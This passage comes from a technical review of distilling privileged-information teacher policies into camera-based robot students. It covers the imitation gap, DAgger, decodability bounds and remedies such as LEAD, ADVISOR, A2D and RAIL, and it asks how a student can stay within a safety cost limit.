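which is lowest at q = ½. The best copy therefore picks a lane at random:

| Policy | Expected reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 10 | 0 |
| Best copy of the teacher | 10 | 0.5 |
| Best deployable policy without inspection | 6.8 | 0.1 |
| Best deployable policy with inspection | 9.2 | 0.1 |

The copy's cost is five times the limit, although the teacher incurs none. Its reward equals the teacher's, so an engineer who compared only rewards would think the copying had worked perfectly. Missing information doesn't fully explain the excess cost, because a policy with the copy's sensors could have stayed within the limit.

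Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, trace this imitation gap to averaging. They prove that the best copy's action probabilities are always an average of the teacher's:

π_copy(a | o) = E[π_teacher(a | s) | o],

where o is the student's input and the average runs over the true states that could have produced it. Such a copy can waste even the information it has. Take the free sensor reading that is right 80% of the time. When the reading is "hazard left", the teacher goes right in 80% of episodes and left in the other 20%, and the copy learns the same mix. Its expected cost is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, compared with 0.2 for always avoiding the lane in the reading.

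For continuous controls, engineers often use squared error instead, as *When Should We Prefer State-to-Visual DAgger Over Visual Reinforcement Learning?* (Mu, Li and colleagues, 2024) does for camera-guided robots. If −1 steers into the left lane and +1 into the right, the student's best output is 0, as it was for the decoder that had to predict the hazard's position. The student therefore drives straight between the lanes, which the teacher never does, and if a wall separates them, it hits the wall in every episode.

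### Actions the teacher never shows

Inspecting lowers the teacher's reward by 1 and gives it no new information, so the teacher never inspects. It never takes the detour either. Cross-entropy training moves all of the student's probability onto actions the teacher takes, so even a student that started out inspecting would stop.

Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, give a similar example from navigation. The teacher sees every neighbouring cell of a grid and can move towards the goal without turning. The student sees only three cells in front of it, so it has to turn to find the obstacles, but the teacher has no need to demonstrate turning.

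A game that Weihs and colleagues call Poisoned Doors shows how hard it can be for a student to learn an action later if its teacher never takes it. One door opens with a long code that stays the same in every episode, and it gives a reward of 1. The other doors need no code, and one of them, chosen at random each episode, gives 2 while the rest give −2. The teacher knows which door gives 2 and opens it. A student without that knowledge does best by entering the code and earning 1. With four doors, a student that copies the teacher picks one of the three unlocked doors at random and earns −2/3 on average. Further training on reward could in principle correct this, but the student has stopped trying the coded door and would have to enter the whole code by chance. Weihs and colleagues consider this practically impossible for a long code, and conclude that starting from the copied policy is strictly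 worse than starting from scratch.

A copy sometimes finds the missing information by accident. In the 1D-Lighthouse task, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with the goal at one end and can see only a short distance. A sensible policy walks to one end and turns back if the goal isn't there. The teacher always walks straight to the goal, so the copy, which can't see that far, steps left or right at random until an end comes into view. If the ends are ten cells away and the agent sees one cell ahead, the copy takes 81 steps on average to see an end, compared with 9 for walking in a straight line. Wandering works here because the teacher uses both actions the search requires, whereas at the fork it never uses the inspection.

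The teacher's cost limit doesn't make the student safer. With a limit of 0.1 and a cost of 0, each update with step size 1 lowers the teacher's multiplier by 0.1, so a multiplier that starts at 2 reaches zero after twenty updates. Zero is the correct multiplier for the teacher because a looser limit would not increase its reward. The correct multiplier for the student is 8 without inspection and 2 with it. Tightening the teacher's limit would not help, because the teacher already has zero cost and would behave the same way, as would the student that copies it.

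### Why DAgger leaves the error in place

The simplest form of copying, behaviour cloning, trains the student only on situations that the teacher reached. After a small mistake, the deployed student may drift into situations missing from its training data and make larger mistakes there. Mammadov and colleagues quote a bound on the resulting loss of return that grows with 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99 this factor is 10,000, so a small mismatch at each step could in the worst case ruin a long episode.

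DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, is the standard remedy for drift. The student acts, and the teacher labels each situation the student reached with the action the teacher would have taken. The training program adds these labels to the dataset, retrains the student, and repeats the cycle. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) distinguishes drift from the problem at the fork, where different true states look the same to the student but require different actions.

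Even ten million recordings of the teacher at the fork would contain "left" in half of the cases and "right" in the other half. DAgger would collect the same labels there, because the student arrives with the same history whether it or the teacher drove. DAgger helps only after the robot has entered a hazard. Its labels then show the student how to back out, whereas a teacher that never enters a hazard provides no examples of leaving one. This reduces the total cost if every step in the hazard adds to it.

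If a student trained with DAgger happens to inspect, the labels that follow all point to the clear lane, so the student can also learn to use the result. But the label for the moment before the inspection is still "left" or "right" rather than "inspect", so the student soon stops inspecting.

DAgger removes one dangerous error of behaviour cloning. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) describes the latching effect, in which a student treats its own past actions as if the teacher had chosen them. Suppose that driving into a lane takes several steps, and that in the teacher's recordings a first turn to the left always means the left lane is clear. A student with memory can learn this rule and apply it to its own first turn, which was a guess, and then continue left with complete confidence but no evidence that the lane is clear. Under DAgger, the teacher's label after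 such a turn is to turn back half of the time, so the student learns that the turn proved nothing, but it still doesn't know which way to go.

Song and colleagues also measured how errors grow with episode length, using simulated walking robots and episodes of 50 to 450 steps. After they adjusted for the average error in predicting the teacher's actions, behaviour cloning's shortfall grew strongly with episode length, more than DAgger's did. Earlier work on similar tasks had found little growth for behaviour cloning when the student could match the teacher exactly. Song and colleagues suggest that the mismatch in information between teacher and student may be a more basic cause of growing errors than a shortage of data.

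### A proof with two states

Cai and colleagues prove that copying can lose reward even with unlimited data. Their result holds for any way of collecting the data, so it covers DAgger, and for a broad family of losses that includes the usual cross-entropy objective. The proof uses a problem with a single decision:

| True state | Reward for action 1 | Reward for action 2 | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
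| A | 1 | 0 | always x |
| B | 0 | ε | y with probability g, otherwise x |

Here ε and g lie between 0 and 1, and a larger g makes the observation more informative. Cai and colleagues set the probability of state A to (1 − g)/(2 − g), so that the two states are equally likely given the observation x.

The teacher takes action 1 in A and action 2 in B. After x, the copy takes each action half the time and expects a reward of

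½ · ½ · 1 + ½ · ½ · ε = (1 + ε)/4.

A policy that always took action 1 after x would earn ½ on average, which is (1 − ε)/4 more than the copy earns there. Since x occurs with probability at least 1 − g, the copy loses at least (1 − ε)(1 − g)/4 overall. For example, with g = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the best policy earns 0.367 and the copy earns 0.217. The loss is 0.15, above the lower bound of 0.1125.

The teacher's labels show which action is best in each state but not how much the choice matters. Choosing correctly in B is worth a tenth as much as in A, yet the loss weights both choices equally. This is a serious defect when mistakes cause accidents. Suppose a shortcut contains a hazard half the time, and the teacher takes it only when it is clear. The copy, which cannot see the hazard, takes the shortcut half the time and has an accident in a quarter of its episodes, whether the hazard is a puddle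 or an open stairwell.

Letting the student always take its most probable action doesn't solve the problem. If the probabilities after observing x were 49% for A and 51% for B, the student would always take action 2 there. Its expected reward after x would then be 0.051, compared with 0.49 for action 1.

The guaranteed loss disappears when g = 1, because the observation then identifies the state. Cai and colleagues generalise this into the deterministic filter condition. The first observation must determine the first state, and after that, the previous state, the latest action and the new observation must together determine the next state. They show that this condition holds exactly when the history determines the true state at every step, which means the problem is decodable. It holds if the starting state is known and the state changes without randomness, however poor the sensors are. It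 also holds if every observation can come from only one state.

Under this condition, engineers can train the teacher on the full state and separately learn a decoder that works out each new state from the previous one. At each step, the deployed student runs the decoder and takes the action the teacher would take in the decoded state. If the decoder makes any error in a fraction ε of episodes, and each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the student's total reward over H steps averages at most Hε below the teacher's. The same bound applies to the extra cost if each step's cost also lies between 0 and 1. Guaranteeing an average of no more than 0.1 extra cost in 1,000-step episodes would require a decoder that makes errors in at most one episode in 10,000. The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that one error could lead to the maximum cost at every step.

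The fork meets the condition after an inspection but not before.

### How the loss depends on uncertainty

Most robots fall between the fork and a perfectly decodable problem. For these cases, Song and colleagues define the decodability error at step h as

E[1 − maxₛ bₕ(s)],

where bₕ is the belief at that step. This is the probability that the best guess at the true state is wrong. It is 0.5 at the fork, 0.2 with the free sensor reading, and 0 after an inspection.

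They then consider a student that draws a state at random from its belief and takes the teacher's action for that state, which gives the same action probabilities as the averaged copy. If total reward per episode lies between 0 and 1, they prove that

teacher's return − student's return ≤ 2 Σₕ (decodability error at step h).

If the student's belief is only approximate, perhaps because it remembers only a few frames, the errors in that belief add a second term.

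The proof bounds how much the probability of any event, including a collision, can differ between the teacher's episodes and the student's. With the sensor reading, the bound on extra collision probability is 0.4, and the true value is 0.32. For the bound to guarantee a collision probability of at most 0.1 when the student copies a collision-free teacher, the decodability errors would have to total at most 0.05 over the episode.

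Whether these errors add up over a long episode depends on how the world moves. Song and colleagues study a model in which each observation identifies the true state except with probability δ, when it can be misleading. If the world moves without randomness, each new observation narrows the belief and nothing widens it again. A student with full memory then loses at most a constant multiple of δ, however long the episode is. A student that remembers only L frames can lose a further

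2H√S (8δ)^(L/2),

where S is the number of states. At δ = 0.005, each additional frame reduces this term by a factor of five.

In a random world, old observations can become useless. Suppose a hazard jumps to a new random place at every step, and 1% of observations give no clue to where it is. The student will fail to match the teacher about once in a hundred steps, no matter how much it remembers. Song and colleagues prove that for every window length, the worst-case mismatch grows in proportion to δH until it reaches a constant level. Ordinary reinforcement learning works from the same poor observations, but it doesn't have to match the teacher, so it can learn the action that works best on average after each observation.

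The bound is often too pessimistic because not every hidden fact changes what the teacher does. If a student can't tell whether a hazard is three or four metres ahead, but the teacher brakes in both cases, copying causes no error. Mammadov and colleagues' condition for a zero imitation gap is that, given the student's observation, the rest of the teacher's observation makes no difference to the teacher's action. Song and colleagues use a graded version, called action-prediction error, in which the most likely teacher action replaces the most likely state. For a deterministic teacher, this error is never larger than the decodability error and can replace it in the bound.

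### Copying and reinforcement learning under motor noise

Song and colleagues tested these predictions on a simulated two-legged walker, dog and humanoid. The teachers received the full state, while the students received a few recent camera images. They compared this approach with reinforcement learning from the same kind of images, without privileged information, and ran each experiment five times.

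The images may have lacked much of the state information that the teachers received. When Song and colleagues trained networks to predict the state from up to five frames, the networks could barely predict some angular velocities. The squared error was 0.82 for the left ankle's angular velocity but only 0.006 for the left elbow's angle, where always predicting the average would give about 1. Better networks or more data might have reduced these errors, so this doesn't prove that the images lacked the information.

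Without added randomness, DAgger gave the best final performance on all three bodies and took less computing time than reinforcement learning. Behaviour cloning was competitive on the walker but fell behind on the dog and the humanoid.

Song and colleagues then added random noise to every motor command in the dog and humanoid tasks, with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and gave the students two, three or four frames. Additional frames did not help DAgger. They sometimes helped reinforcement learning, but training took longer. Reinforcement learning generally improved relative to DAgger as the noise increased, and outperformed it at the higher levels.

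This matches the theory's prediction about randomness, but a direct measurement of one of the quantities it relies on was less convincing. Song and colleagues estimated how much a short window of frames misses compared with ten frames. The estimate was highest for the dog, where reinforcement learning came closest to the best performance, and motor noise barely changed it. They note that the estimate relies on simplified learned beliefs and on situations the teacher reached. The tasks have no cost limit and require no deliberate search for information, which their analysis leaves out.

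### Why a noisier teacher can be better to copy

The teacher that performs best may not be the best one to copy. Song and colleagues trained teachers under motor noise of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, then copied each one with DAgger in an environment with noise of 0.2. Some teachers trained with more noise than 0.2 had more predictable actions, and their students earned more reward than the student of the 0.2 teacher, substantially more for the humanoid and modestly more for the dog. When the environment had no motor noise, the best student came from a teacher trained without noise.

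Song and colleagues offer a toy model of why this might happen. Suppose steering values from 0 to 10 are safe in one state, and values from 1 to 11 are safe in a second state that looks the same to the student. A teacher without motor noise can choose any safe value, so it might choose 0 in the first state and 11 in the second. Each choice would be unsafe in the other state. If motor noise can shift the steering by up to 4, the teacher has to stay between 4 and 6 in the first state and between 5 and 7 in the second. All of those values are safe in both states, so the student can safely copy either choice. Too much noise would leave no completely safe value, and the teacher's actions might diverge again. They stress that the model shows only one possible mechanism.

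At the fork, noise of this kind would not bring the teacher's choices closer together, because there is no safe action between the lanes. But noise can help in a different way when the teacher has a cost limit. Suppose the motors send the robot into the wrong lane with probability p, while the detour always works. For p above 0.1, a teacher that always took a lane would exceed its limit, so it has to take the detour in some episodes. The student copies that mixture:

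| Chance of the wrong lane in teacher training | How often the teacher takes a lane | Teacher's cost | Student's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 50% | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In the last row, the noise makes the teacher's knowledge of the hazard useless, and copying the teacher produces the best policy available without inspection. With any less noise, the student exceeds the limit even though the teacher meets it.

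### Results with a cost limit

The most direct evidence on copying under a cost limit comes from a baseline in the PIGDreamer study. Huang and colleagues trained a teacher on privileged information with a Lagrangian penalty and distilled it into a camera-based student. On Safety-Gymnasium, with a cost limit of 2 per episode, the student exceeded the limit on all five tasks:

| Task | Student's reward | Student's cost | PIGDreamer's reward | PIGDreamer's cost |
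|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 11.74 | 3.08 | 17.37 | 0.93 |
| RacecarGoal1 | 10.21 | 3.47 | 10.99 | 1.17 |
| PointGoal2 | 6.59 | 4.54 | 11.61 | 1.31 |
| PointButton1 | 6.77 | 11.12 | 5.97 | 2.01 |
| PointPush1 | 12.26 | 12.37 | 17.10 | 1.15 |

Two of these tasks show that reward can be a poor indicator of the problem. On RacecarGoal1, the student's reward was only 7% below PIGDreamer's, but its cost was about three times as high. On PointButton1, it earned more reward than PIGDreamer, but its cost was more than five times the limit. PIGDreamer's costs differ between published tables, so the comparison with the limit is more reliable than the comparison with PIGDreamer.

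The Guard benchmark includes SafeDreamer, which trains without privileged information. Each cell gives reward, then cost:

| Method | Ant, 8 hazards | Ant, 8 "ghosts" | Humanoid, 8 hazards | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDreamer | 2.54 / 1.00 | 10.67 / 0.93 | 0.34 / 10.80 | 4.52 / 4.24 |
| Distilled student | 1.32 / 10.52 | 0.50 / 1.02 | 1.41 / 24.07 | 1.08 / 11.87 |

The student had almost three times SafeDreamer's mean cost and about a quarter of SafeDreamer's mean reward, and it took 43% longer to train. Its cost was low only on the "ghosts" task, where it earned almost no reward. On the other two tasks, its cost was far higher than SafeDreamer's.

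Huang and colleagues blame the information gap between the teacher's input and the camera images. The pattern fits that explanation, but their tables don't list the teacher's own cost, so the teacher may have exceeded the limit too. The student may also have copied the teacher poorly for other reasons, such as too little training. Training a second student with the teacher's full input would help separate these causes. If that student stayed within the limit and the camera-based student didn't, the missing information would be the likely explanation.

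### Where copying works well

Copying works best when the privileged state conveniently describes something the student can also observe. Mu and colleagues compared DAgger with asymmetric actor-critic training on 16 tasks, including robot arms, walking bodies and dexterous hands. In the robot-arm tasks, the teacher received the exact positions of objects, while the student had two cameras with depth. The comparison was fairer than most because the critic in the actor-critic method also received the privileged state.

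DAgger did much better than the actor-critic policies on the hard tasks, which Mu and colleagues defined as those where even training on the full state took more than 4 million steps. It did about as well or slightly worse on the easy ones. Its final performance was steadier, while the actor-critic policies sometimes fluctuated or lost skills they had learned. DAgger didn't clearly need fewer simulator steps, but it took less time overall on most tasks, even including the teacher's training. Mu and colleagues think the noisy updates of trial-and-error learning make it hard to train an image network, whereas DAgger uses trial and error only to train a small network that takes the state as input.

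Cai and colleagues found a similar advantage in eight sets of small, randomly generated problems that met their condition. Distillation had the highest average reward in all eight, though its lead over the runner-up was usually smaller than the standard deviation. The air-hockey student with a simple memory is another favourable case, because the hidden puck moves predictably. None of these experiments had a separate cost limit, so steady rewards don't show how often rare collisions would occur.

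Engineers can look for places where copying will fail before they train a student. *From Privileged Control to Deployable Adaptation* (2026) proposes searching the teacher's data for pairs of samples that look nearly the same to the student but come from different hidden conditions. If the teacher's actions in a pair differ, no student that acts only on the current observation can match both. Some errors are acceptable, though, if their effect on the task is small enough. Under a cost limit, engineers could measure that effect by swapping the two actions in the simulator and recording the cost. Swapping a slight left turn for a slight right turn might add no cost in an open room, but every such swap at the fork would send the robot into the hazard.

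## How can the teacher or the training be changed to make the student safe?

Engineers can hide from the teacher what the student can't see, penalize the teacher for actions the student can't match, train the teacher on the student's results, or let the student learn from its own rewards as well as from the teacher. Each remedy has produced better students in experiments. But none reliably keeps a student within a cost limit unless the training program also measures cost on episodes when the student acts alone. The seven main studies of these remedies set no cost limit.

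At the fork, the remedies produce the following students. Each cell gives reward, then cost, and the limit is 0.1:

| Training | Without inspection | With inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the all-seeing teacher | 10 / 0.5 | 10 / 0.5 |
| Hide the hazard from the teacher and change nothing else | 10 / 0.5 | 10 / 0.5 |
| Hide it and forbid the teacher to enter an unchecked lane | 6 / 0 | 9 / 0 |
| Penalize mismatched actions weakly | 10 / 0.5 | 10 / 0.5 |
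| Penalize mismatched actions strongly | 6 / 0 | 9 / 0 |
| Train the teacher on the student's reward, ignoring cost | 10 / 0.5 | 10 / 0.5 |
| Train the teacher or the student on reward and cost, with a multiplier that follows the student's cost | 6.8 / 0.1 | 9.2 / 0.1 |

### Hiding hazards from the teacher

The best evidence for taking information away from the teacher comes from driving. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) uses the CARLA driving simulator and a teacher called PDM-Lite, a set of hand-written rules that uses the exact position and speed of every road user. The student drives from cameras and lidar, a laser range sensor.

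Their modified teacher ignores road users and traffic lights outside the student's camera view. It drives no faster than the posted limit or the typical speed of nearby traffic, whichever is lower, because the student may not have seen the sign. It also brakes for visible hazards nearby, even when it predicts no collision from their exact speeds. It slows down at night and in heavy rain. When it turns across traffic, it treats oncoming vehicles as larger than they are. These wider margins resemble those of the noisier teachers that Song and colleagues found easier to copy.

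Nguyen and colleagues then trained the same student network on the same amount of data from each teacher. They measured the driving score, which multiplies the fraction of the route completed by a factor that shrinks with every infraction:

| Benchmark | Student of the old teacher | Student of the modified teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Longest6 v2 (36 routes of about 2 km) | 22.51 | 34.05 |
| Bench2Drive (220 routes of about 150 m) | 83.56 | 84.94 |

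Each figure is an average over three trained students. The improvement is much larger on the long routes, where a student has more chances to make a mistake.

The teacher's own score on Longest6 v2 stayed at 73, but its average route completion fell from 100% to 93%, so its infraction factor must have improved. On Bench2Drive, the share of routes it completed without any infraction rose from 92.3% to 96.6%. The new teacher gave up some progress for safety, a tradeoff that isn't visible in a score combining the two.

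Nguyen and colleagues counted eight types of infraction per 100 km driven by the students, including collisions with pedestrians, vehicles and fixed objects, leaving the lane, and running red lights. Infractions generally fell with each improvement, but route deviations rose. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the rise to a later change in how the student receives its route. The new student no longer steers sharply back towards the next route point after straying.

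Hiding a hazard from the teacher makes the teacher easier to copy but not more cautious. Suppose a rule-based teacher at the fork no longer receives the hazard's position. It treats both lanes as clear and drives into one, and the student can copy this perfectly. The imitation gap is zero, but the expected cost is still 0.5. The teacher also needs a rule for places it can't observe, such as taking the detour unless it has inspected.

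Nguyen and colleagues changed both what the teacher can see and how cautiously it drives, so we can't tell how much of the 11.5-point gain came from each change. Most of the caution they describe is a response to darkness, bad weather or road users visible to the car. Protecting a child behind a parked truck requires a different rule, which is to slow down beside anything that could hide a person.

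Engineers could instead train the blinded teacher by reinforcement learning. The simulator would still count the hidden hazards toward the cost, so the teacher would learn how much caution they warrant. At the fork, this teacher would find the best deployable policy within the cost limit, because it would be solving the same problem as the student. Its remaining advantage would be easier training, since it could learn from a few exact numbers instead of images.

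LEAD's approach has to be hand-tuned for each domain, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge. It also leaves a large gap on the long routes, where the student scores 34 and the teacher 73. Giving the student more sensors can close part of that gap. In a later version of the student, adding lidar and radar to the cameras raised the score from 43 to 54.

### Penalizing actions the student can't match

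A learned teacher can discover for itself which behaviour is easy to copy. Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, train teacher and student together and give the teacher the objective

E[Σₜ γᵗ (r(sₜ, aₜ) − k · KL(teacher's action probabilities ‖ student's))],

where k sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty acts in two ways. As a deduction from reward, it steers the teacher away from situations in which the two policies will disagree. Training also pulls the teacher's action probabilities directly towards the student's in the situations it does reach. To avoid rendering a camera image at every step, a third network learns to predict the student's actions from the teacher's inputs.

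The effect at the fork is easy to calculate. Suppose the teacher takes the clear lane with probability p and the detour otherwise. A student that copies it perfectly takes each lane with probability p/2, so the divergence is p ln 2. The teacher's objective is then

10p + 6(1 − p) − k p ln 2 = 6 + (4 − k ln 2)p.

If k is below 4/ln 2, or about 5.8, the teacher always takes the clear lane and the student guesses. If k is higher, both always take the detour. When inspection is available, the student can match whatever the teacher does after seeing the result, so inspecting incurs no penalty. The teacher then prefers inspecting to driving straight in if k is above 1/ln 2, or about 1.4.

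So the penalty can train a robot to look, even though the teacher already has the answer. But neither threshold depends on the hazard's cost, because the teacher always avoids the hazard and the penalty measures only disagreement with the teacher. The penalty also can't produce the 20/80 mix that the limit allows, except by chance at the exact threshold.

Messikommer and colleagues found both kinds of adaptation. In a maze with lava, the teacher could see a safe path that the student couldn't distinguish from the lava. The penalized teacher walked around the whole maze, and its student reached the goal in every test. In simulated drone flight among pillars, the teacher knew the distance to each obstacle, and the student had a forward-facing camera. The penalized teacher learned to turn the camera in the direction of flight, although it didn't need to do so for its own navigation.

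The drone students succeeded in 46% of flights, compared with 38% when the student had no influence on the teacher and 8% with DAgger. In a third task, a robot arm opened a drawer, and the penalized teacher learned to keep the arm from blocking the camera's view of the handle. Students succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 61% without the influence. These success rates don't show how many failures were collisions. More than half of the drone flights still failed, although every teacher succeeded more than 98% of the time.

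Researchers disagree about how much the choice of k matters. Messikommer and colleagues varied the weight of the reward deduction fourfold in the drawer task and got success rates between 77% and 95%, which they consider robust. Mammadov and colleagues consider the weight sensitive and dependent on the environment. The fork supports the second view, since a small change in the weight near a threshold reduces the student's cost from 0.5 to 0.

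### Restricting the teacher to shared information

Mammadov and colleagues avoid the penalty with RAIL, a method that trains one encoder for the teacher's observations and another for the student's. Both encoders produce the same kind of code. A contrastive loss makes the two codes similar when they come from the same moment and different otherwise, which favours information that both observations contain. The policy receives only the code, so at deployment engineers replace the teacher's encoder with the student's and keep the policy.

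Reward must not influence the encoders. If it does, training puts the teacher's private knowledge back into the code because that knowledge earns reward. Success rates on three navigation tasks show how much this matters:

| Student's training | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | 38% | 15% | 84% |
| Penalized teacher | 37% | 74% | 49% |
| RAIL | 100% | 100% | 98% |
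| RAIL, with encoders that reward can change | 28% | 18% | 71% |
| Reinforcement learning without a teacher | 100% | 100% | 78% |

In Corners, only the teacher observes which corner of a grid is the target. A policy that acts on the shared code has to visit the corners until it finds the right one. TunnelVision is the grid in which the student has to turn to see obstacles. Hitting one ends the episode, so a success rate of 100% means no collisions. But reinforcement learning without a teacher did equally well on these two tasks. RAIL most clearly outperformed it in CollectHealth, a 3D task with more complex observations, and in a simulated running task.

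The penalized teachers also performed worse themselves. In the running task, their average return was 963, compared with 2,187 for an ordinary teacher and 2,628 for RAIL's teacher.

If the teacher's code leaks no private information, the teacher and student behave alike, so a limit on the teacher's cost also works for the student. To look for leaks, Mammadov and colleagues trained a probe to predict the target corner from the code. It was right 25.4% of the time, close to the 25% expected by chance. They offer no formal guarantee against leaks, however, and a leak could let the teacher meet a cost limit that the student exceeds. Suppose the code at the fork reveals enough for the teacher to choose the clear lane 90% of the time. The teacher can then take a lane in every episode at a cost of 0.1, exactly the limit, while a student without the leaked information has a cost of 0.5.

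### Training the teacher on the student's results

*Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs* (Warrington, Lavington and colleagues, 2020) changes the teacher's training objective. Its algorithm, A2D, trains the teacher to maximise the reward the student earns by copying it.

The Frozen Lake task shows why this is necessary. An agent must cross a lake with a patch of weak ice placed randomly in the middle. It loses 2 points for each step, gains 20 for reaching the goal, and loses 100 for falling through the ice. The teacher is given the location of the weak ice, but the student's image doesn't show it. In a second task, Tiger Door, the agent can take a detour to press a button that reveals the information the student needs.

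| Average reward | Frozen Lake | Tiger Door |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher that sees everything | 10.66 | 6 |
| Student that copies it | −26.6 | −54 |
| Best policy for the student | 4 | 2 |

The best policy walks around the lake in the first task and presses the button in the second, but the copied policy never does either. Its score of −54 in Tiger Door is consistent with guessing at random, since it is the average of 6 for a right guess and −114 for a wrong one.

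A2D repeats three steps. It collects episodes, which after an initial phase come from the student alone. It then updates the teacher, and finally it trains the student to copy the updated teacher, as in DAgger. The teacher's update follows the gradient

E[ (π_T(a | s) / π_S(a | h)) · Q_S(h, a) · ∇ log π_T(a | s) ],

where π_T is the teacher, π_S is the student, and the ratio corrects for the fact that the student chose the action. The important term is Q_S(h, a), the student's expected future reward after history h and action a. At the fork, this value is the same for the left lane wherever the hazard is. The teacher therefore gets no credit for choosing the clear lane, and it compares a blind guess with the detour or an inspection.

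The student learns from the teacher's labels how to use an inspection, so inspecting soon has a high value for the student. A2D can then pass this value on to the teacher.

Warrington and colleagues prove that exact versions of these updates converge to the best policy for the student's observations if the networks are flexible enough. In 20 runs per task, only A2D reliably found the best policy in both grids. It needed about as many steps as reinforcement learning on the full state, while reinforcement learning from images failed within the same budget.

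They also tested a driving scene in which a child may run out from behind a parked truck. The child is present in half of the trials. A teacher that knows whether the child is there slows down only when necessary, and a student that copies it drives on until the child appears, when it may be too late to stop. A2D learned more slowly than copying, but it earned more reward and avoided the collisions.

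Unlike the exact algorithm, the practical one estimates Q_S partly from each episode's outcome, which depends on the true state. Warrington and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the teacher's gradient, though they say the bias is small in most environments. With a hidden hazard like the one at the fork, the bias would determine what the teacher learns. A single outcome shows which lane was clear, so the teacher would learn to take that lane again. These differences in outcome would average out in the student's own gradient, as they do with a history-state critic. But the teacher can tell the states apart, so its update needs a cost estimate based only on the student's history.

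A2D also depends on the penalty the designer sets for a hazard, which is fixed at 100 in Frozen Lake. At the fork, the student always guesses if a fixed penalty is below the value at which the multiplier would settle, and never guesses if it is above. A designer rarely knows that value in advance.

### Mixing imitation with reinforcement learning

Sometimes engineers can't change the teacher, or don't want to. They can still let the student depart from it. ADVISOR, the method that Weihs and colleagues proposed for the imitation gap, gives each training example the loss

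w · (imitation loss) + (1 − w) · (reinforcement learning loss), with w = exp(−α d).

The engineer chooses the constant α. To get d, ADVISOR trains an auxiliary policy only to copy the teacher from the student's observations, then measures how far the copy's action probabilities are from the teacher's. The weight w is near 1 where the copy succeeds, so the student imitates the teacher there and learns mainly from reward where the copy fails.

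Before an inspection at the fork, the copy gives each lane a probability of 1/2, so d is ln 2 and w is 2^(−α). With α = 4, imitation has a weight of only 1/16, but it still pulls the student into the lanes. A multiplier that follows the student's cost can compensate by settling at about 8.7 instead of 8 when there is no inspection. After an inspection, the copy is exact and w is 1, so the student learns from the teacher to use the result.

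On the Poisoned Doors task, ADVISOR scored 1, the most that a student without the teacher's knowledge can expect. Pure imitation scored −0.59, pure reinforcement learning 0, and the best earlier combination of the two −0.17. In a grid with rivers of lava, ADVISOR scored 0.96 and imitation 0.88. When Weihs and colleagues made the teacher give random advice near the goal, ADVISOR still scored 0.94, while imitation fell to 0.02. But in a search for household objects, reinforcement learning alone did slightly better, ending with a success rate of 31.6% compared with ADVISOR's 29.9%.

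*PriPG-RL* (Amiri, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) uses a critic to decide how strongly the student should imitate its teacher. The teacher is a planner that knows where the obstacles are, and the student is a policy for a four-legged robot that receives only the robot's position and the goal's. The planner controls the robot for the first 100,000 steps. After that, the student acts and learns from reward, with an extra pull towards the planner's action. The strength of the pull depends on a sigmoid of how much better the critic rates the planner's action than the student's.

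In five training runs, the student reached the goal every time and never crashed. An earlier planner-guided method succeeded 35% of the time and crashed the other 65%. But the six obstacles were in the same places in every episode, so the planner's action depended only on information the student also had, and the student could memorize the layout. The result is useful for a robot in a fixed building, but the experiment doesn't test hazards that move between episodes.

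Two details of the method would cause trouble at the fork. First, when the critic rates the two actions equally, the sigmoid is 0.5, so half of the pull remains. Second, Amiri and colleagues prove that the pull is towards a weighted average of the planner's actions. They present this as an advantage, because disagreement among those actions adds nothing to the gradient. But at the fork that average points between the lanes, like the output of a student trained with squared error.

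Zou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Stem*, keep a small, constant amount of imitation. They add a safety policy to a large pretrained model that controls a robot arm. The large model proposes a motion, and the safety policy adjusts it to avoid obstacles. The student's loss is its reinforcement learning loss plus 0.1 · KL(student ‖ teacher). In the task of putting objects into a container, distillation made a large difference:

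| Scene | Collision-free success, without and with distillation | Collisions, without and with distillation |
|---|---|---|
| No obstacles | 29% → 71% | – |
| Fixed obstacles | 5% → 58% | 31% → 18% |
| Moving obstacles | 9% → 60% | 44% → 12% |

The teacher's privileged information was the position of the target object. The student received the position and size of every obstacle, so the hazards weren't hidden. The experiment shows that a teacher can help a student return to its task after it has avoided an obstacle, which is a different problem from the one at the fork.

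Their loss measures divergence in the opposite direction from the usual one, which would matter with a hidden hazard. Ordinary distillation averages the teacher's probabilities over the true states. With KL(student ‖ teacher), the best copy takes their geometric mean, which is small for any action that the teacher almost never takes in one of the states. Suppose the teacher at the fork takes the clear lane 99% of the time, the detour 1% of the time, and the hazardous lane once in a million. An ordinary copy takes a lane in 99% of episodes. The reversed loss gives the detour a probability of about 83%, and the expected cost is 0.08. This would meet the limit, but only by luck, because the result depends on how rarely the teacher takes the hazardous lane. If the teacher took it once in ten thousand episodes, the copy's expected cost would be about 0.33.

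### Whose cost the multiplier should follow

If the multiplier is updated using the cost of a teacher that sees the full simulator state, it falls to zero at the fork, regardless of the student's cost. Adapting the teacher to the student's reward alone doesn't help, because a student that isn't penalized for hazards gets the most reward by guessing.

Mixed episodes, in which the teacher chooses some of the actions, cause a subtler error. DAgger and A2D can produce them early in training. If the teacher makes half of the decisions at the fork without inspection, half of the episodes carry no risk. The student can then take a lane 40% of the time, for an average cost of 0.2, before the measured average reaches 0.1. Engineers can still train the student on mixed episodes, but they should update the multiplier only from episodes in which the current student makes every decision.

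The student's measured cost could also set the penalized teacher's penalty weight k, increasing it while the student exceeds the limit. At the fork without inspection, k would then hover around 5.8, and the student would meet the limit only on average over many rounds, as it does under the plain multiplier rule.

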